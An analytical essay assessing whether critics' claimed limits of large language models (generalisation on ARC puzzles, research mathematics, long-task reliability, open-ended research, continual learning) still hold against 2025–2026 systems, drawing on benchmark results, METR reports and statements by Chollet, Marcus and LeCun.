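The shortfall on the altered passages fell from 61 points to 31, so Bowman is right that the old figure misrepresents the newer systems. But the distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. A critic could fairly answer that the weakness had shrunk by half but remained, and that a careful description of it would still have been true in 2020.

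Analyses of models also lag behind the models' release. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median delay was nearly three years, compared with two at a conference later in 2021. Researchers have decent reasons for this, because careful analysis takes time and an older model lets them build on earlier results. But anybody who reads the literature as a whole will be comparing the newest systems' successes with their predecessors' failures. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer and very similar DeBERTa got 96% right.

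Another of Bowman's examples is how researchers interpret a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the outside world. But on that definition, the argument doesn't imply anything about how well such a system will translate or answer questions, and other authors have cited it as though it did. Two of them used it to motivate a new training technique that still relied on form alone, which makes no sense if the argument is correct.

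He means adversarial tests, for which people write questions until they find some that a particular model gets wrong. If a test contains only those questions, the model scores zero because of how they were chosen, however good it is. Where the right answer is a matter of judgement, someone could even build such a test on which a careful person would score zero. A low score proves that failures exist (claim 1), but it can't show how common they are.

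Bowman thinks this matters for two reasons. A company that finds a system useful will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. A field that underestimates its systems will also be badly prepared if they become dangerous. He suggests that anyone who reports a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

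He chose most of his examples to illustrate underclaiming, so they don't establish how common it is. Better scores on an old test may also partly reflect questions that leaked into the training data. Neither objection weakens his rule, because it only calls for information that authors already have.

The rule would also help interpret the growth that Kostikova and colleagues found, because they counted abstracts without recording which model had failed. If the delay in LLM research is similar to the one Bowman measured, many of the failures reported in papers from early 2025 were failures of models that developers had already replaced.

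### Doubt about the method, or work on improving it?

Kostikova and colleagues suggest that the growing share of papers on limits may reflect a more critical attitude after the early enthusiasm for LLMs. Their ratings are also consistent with a less dramatic interpretation.

| Rating | What the abstract does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't mention LLMs | 12,277 |
| 1 | Mentions LLMs but not their limits | 12,430 |
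| 2 | Mentions a limit briefly, for example to justify a new method | 24,721 |
| 3 | Discusses one or two limits in some detail, but not as the main subject | 7,331 |
| 4 | Makes several limits a major subject | 6,758 |
| 5 | Is entirely about limits | 559 |

Of the abstracts that mention LLMs, 76% mention some limit. The largest group mentions one only in passing, and half of the 14,648 papers that discuss limits have another main subject. Researchers need to justify a new method, and they usually do so by pointing out what existing methods get wrong. One preprint in the collection, for example, notes that attackers can still make LLMs produce harmful text, then presents a more efficient attack.

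Some of the topics are methods for fixing models. "Knowledge editing", for example, means correcting a fact inside a trained model without retraining it, and papers on it often report that the edits damage the model's other abilities. Researchers who work on this presumably think the model is worth correcting. Others may study failures because they expect the whole approach to fail, and the count includes both groups.

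Papers therefore provide evidence mainly about claims 1 and 2, and seldom address claims 3 and 4. Kostikova and colleagues say that researchers increasingly see hallucination as inherent in the architecture of LLMs, but they cite only two papers for this. One is the proof by Xu and colleagues, which covers computable models in general. Distinguishing doubts about current methods from attempts to repair them would require recording whether each paper proposes to fix the model or replace it, and whether its authors tried the same test on larger models.

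## How the alleged limits have fared against later systems

Anyone can test several of the alleged limits by giving the same problems to successive generations of systems. Since 2025, models have gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on some tests, mostly ones whose answers a computer can check. Progress on messy or open-ended work has been slower, and there is little evidence about continual learning.

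### Problems unlike the training data

Chollet tied his doubts to a test more closely than any other critic. The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reports him saying in 2024 that systems like GPT-4o apply memorised patterns, which works well "until you introduce any amount of novelty". ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run his tests, described the original ARC puzzles that year as "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI". The best score on the puzzles was 34% at the time, and leading models now get 98.5%.

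The harder sequel, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), every puzzle is unique, and none requires language or factual knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that at least two members of the public solved each one. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. ARC Prize doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for these scores, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the rise. But developers can train a model on many similar puzzles, which may explain some of it.

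ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. People can solve all the games, but the best model at release scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July, although it had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, so skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle had not carried over to another. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

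Most headlines gave Astra's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the game. Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model. On the Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. On the Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9%, the model's hidden reasoning also carries over between requests. When the conversation gets long, a procedure called compaction shortens it so the model can keep using its earlier work.

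The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra plays when it has to organise its own memory, and the 99.9% measures Astra together with OpenAI's system for managing memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still got 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

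The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players didn't have to rely on notes to remember their last move. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

A harness can also contain so much human help that the score is a poor measure of the model's ability. In a test described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet rules out such harnesses. But he accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

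By November, new flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored between 97% and 100% on ARC Prize's results page. The page doesn't list the harness, but its figure for Astra matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer models probably also used their providers' own memory systems.

On the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person, and it admits it was wrong. The result counts against the complaint that models always need far more experience than people to learn something new. It doesn't address Sutskever's version, which includes the enormous amount of training a model gets before it encounters the game.

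Other tests still show a weakness with unfamiliar material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The obvious explanation is that Astra was familiar with the historical vulnerabilities, though the rebuilt test may also be harder for other reasons.

### Mathematics

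Bengio argued in 2019 that deep learning had achieved fast intuition but not deliberate reasoning. Mathematics is a good test of deliberate reasoning, and the improvement there has been at least as large as on the ARC puzzles. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026 Astra solved 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

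The two figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. Faulty questions therefore caused some of the early failures. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so the errors can't explain a score of 5%.

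Models have since been used on more than test questions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* on 26 November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He added that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is a commentator's account, not the proof itself, but if it is right, few people will still say that such systems can't reason.

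Later systems have not affected some of the critics' claims about mathematics. Sutton had already conceded that a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions without acting in the world. Hassabis said that coming up with an important new conjecture, as Riemann did with the Riemann hypothesis, is much harder than proving someone else's.

### Reliability on long tasks

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do without making a fatal mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) first defined it in hours of human work at a 50% success rate. The forecasts described earlier used the same unit, but for an 80% success rate. AXRP's *47* (2026) opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure refers to how long the work would take a human,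 not how long the model works.

A horizon also depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents often have the skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

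P(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is its 50% horizon. For an 80% chance of success, t must be about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, and an employer who wanted 99% reliability could give it only tasks of up to 14 minutes.

The real gap between the two horizons is wider. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, less than a fifth as long. The model must therefore fail at some fairly short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Horizons this long are also hard to measure, because METR has few tasks that take people days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

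Models do worse on real jobs than on METR's test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In the spring, Mythos Preview had already achieved an 80% success rate on METR tasks that would take a person about three hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

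Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. By his calculation, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's internal data imply at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to a selection effect, because tests that a computer can mark have to consist of clear-cut tasks, and much real work isn't clear-cut. This explanation is persuasive, but the exact multiples depend on extrapolating METR's chart. OpenAI's figures also rose quickly, from 23% in March for the shorter tasks and from 13% for the longer ones. The true improvement may be larger or smaller, because staff could have changed the tasks they gave the agents as the models got better.

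In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general capabilities index.

Newer models also still make false statements. According to TNW, OpenAI reports a 4.2% hallucination rate for Astra, after briefly displaying 2%. That is low, but it is the company's own figure, and it depends on which questions the company asks and how often the model declines to answer. It can't be compared with the 26% and 75% error rates that OpenAI reported for older models on SimpleQA.

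### Research without a clear right answer

To make the breakthroughs that critics think AGI needs, a model has to choose good questions as well as answer them. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors read the resulting papers and rejected both. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they match a prediction by some of Field and colleagues' interviewees that having ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out.

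METR found the same pattern with newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the likely reason. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree then.

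OpenAI's staff also credit people with most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises interviews with them. Post-training and safety researchers attributed every main idea behind Astra and its successor to humans. Some pretraining researchers had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

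Models can speed up research a lot without having the best ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

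Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR also wants far more concrete evidence.

### Learning after training

Sutton, Karpathy and Hassabis all call for continual learning, and its absence is the alleged limit for which 2026 brought the least evidence of change. In an April interview, Hassabis still listed continual learning among the unsolved problems, along with memory and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said AGI could still be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, so he evidently thinks continual learning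 can be solved soon.

ARC-AGI-3 provides indirect evidence that good memory systems could do much of what critics want from continual learning. Astra learns the rules of a game while playing it, and it learns them much better when its earlier reasoning stays available. But its weights don't change during play, and Sutton seems to require a lasting change in the network. The test also can't measure whether a model would get better at a job over months, as a new employee does.

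### Did scaling do it?

Optimists say that the method overcame its supposed limits. They see reinforcement learning as another way of adjusting the same weights, and spending more on it as scaling. Critics reply that reinforcement learning, tools and added memory are new methods, and that pure scaling therefore did fall short.

The history of the ARC tests supports the critics on this point. ARC Prize (2025) says AI "moved beyond pure memorization" in late 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a reasoning model, rather than when a larger language model arrived. A year later, ARC Prize described reasoning systems as a new technology on a par with LLMs and said that AGI would need further new ideas. The two Astra scores are even cleaner evidence because both came from the same model. Better memory raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% without extra training.

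Other evidence is harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Scaling could still have contributed, since steady growth in computing power could have produced the usual progress while better methods produced the additional progress.

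The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing power. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to 50%. After that, the amount can at most double unless the developer's total computing power grows. If so, recent progress came from a kind of scaling that can't continue at the same speed.

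How the four claims have fared depends on which side is right about the additions.

| Claim | If the additions are part of the same approach | If the additions are new methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems now fail at something | Out of date for ARC puzzles and FrontierMath; still true of long real-world tasks, research judgement and continual learning | The same |
| 2. The method causes the failure | Wrong about the puzzles and the mathematics | Possibly right about pretraining alone |
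| 3. Scaling will not remove it | Wrong about the puzzles and the mathematics; undecided about the rest | Plausible for pretraining, but never fully tested, because developers changed the method |
| 4. Current approaches are insufficient for AGI | Undecided | Plausible for the approaches of 2022; undecided for those of 2026 |

A critic who said in 2022 that larger language models wouldn't be enough can reasonably claim to have been right so far. The prediction that solving such problems would mean giving up LLMs is much harder to defend, since developers solved them by adding to LLMs. The 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted scaling may have meant either claim, so we can't tell from these results whether they were right.

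### What Chollet, Marcus and LeCun say now

Chollet has conceded the most. He accepted that OpenAI's general-purpose settings were fair, and he reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra, which calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization". The post also says that Astra isn't AGI, on the grounds that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, told TNW that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

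ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't necessarily moving the goalposts. The speed at which the tests become obsolete is a bigger problem for sceptics. The original ARC puzzles were difficult for AI for about five years. It took 16 months from launch for a system to score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and six months on ARC-AGI-3, though only with the provider's memory system.

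In September, Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to the business publication Expansión. He could also point to how Astra plays games. ARC Prize found that it writes notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, with rules, coordinates and planned moves, and that in another set-up it wrote search programs for individual games. This is symbolic reasoning by any ordinary standard, and Marcus has said since the 1990s that networks need it. But the network came up with the symbols itself rather than having them built in, as LeCun and Browning argued in 2022 that networks could.

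LeCun's position has changed least. In October he granted that LLMs do very well at mathematics and programming, but said the physical world is the hard part. None of the results above contradicts him. Astra seems to form a working model of each game, which is roughly what he says LLMs lack, but a game with exact rules is as predictable as a mathematical proof. An LLM-based robot that could tidy a stranger's kitchen without special training would be much stronger evidence against his view.
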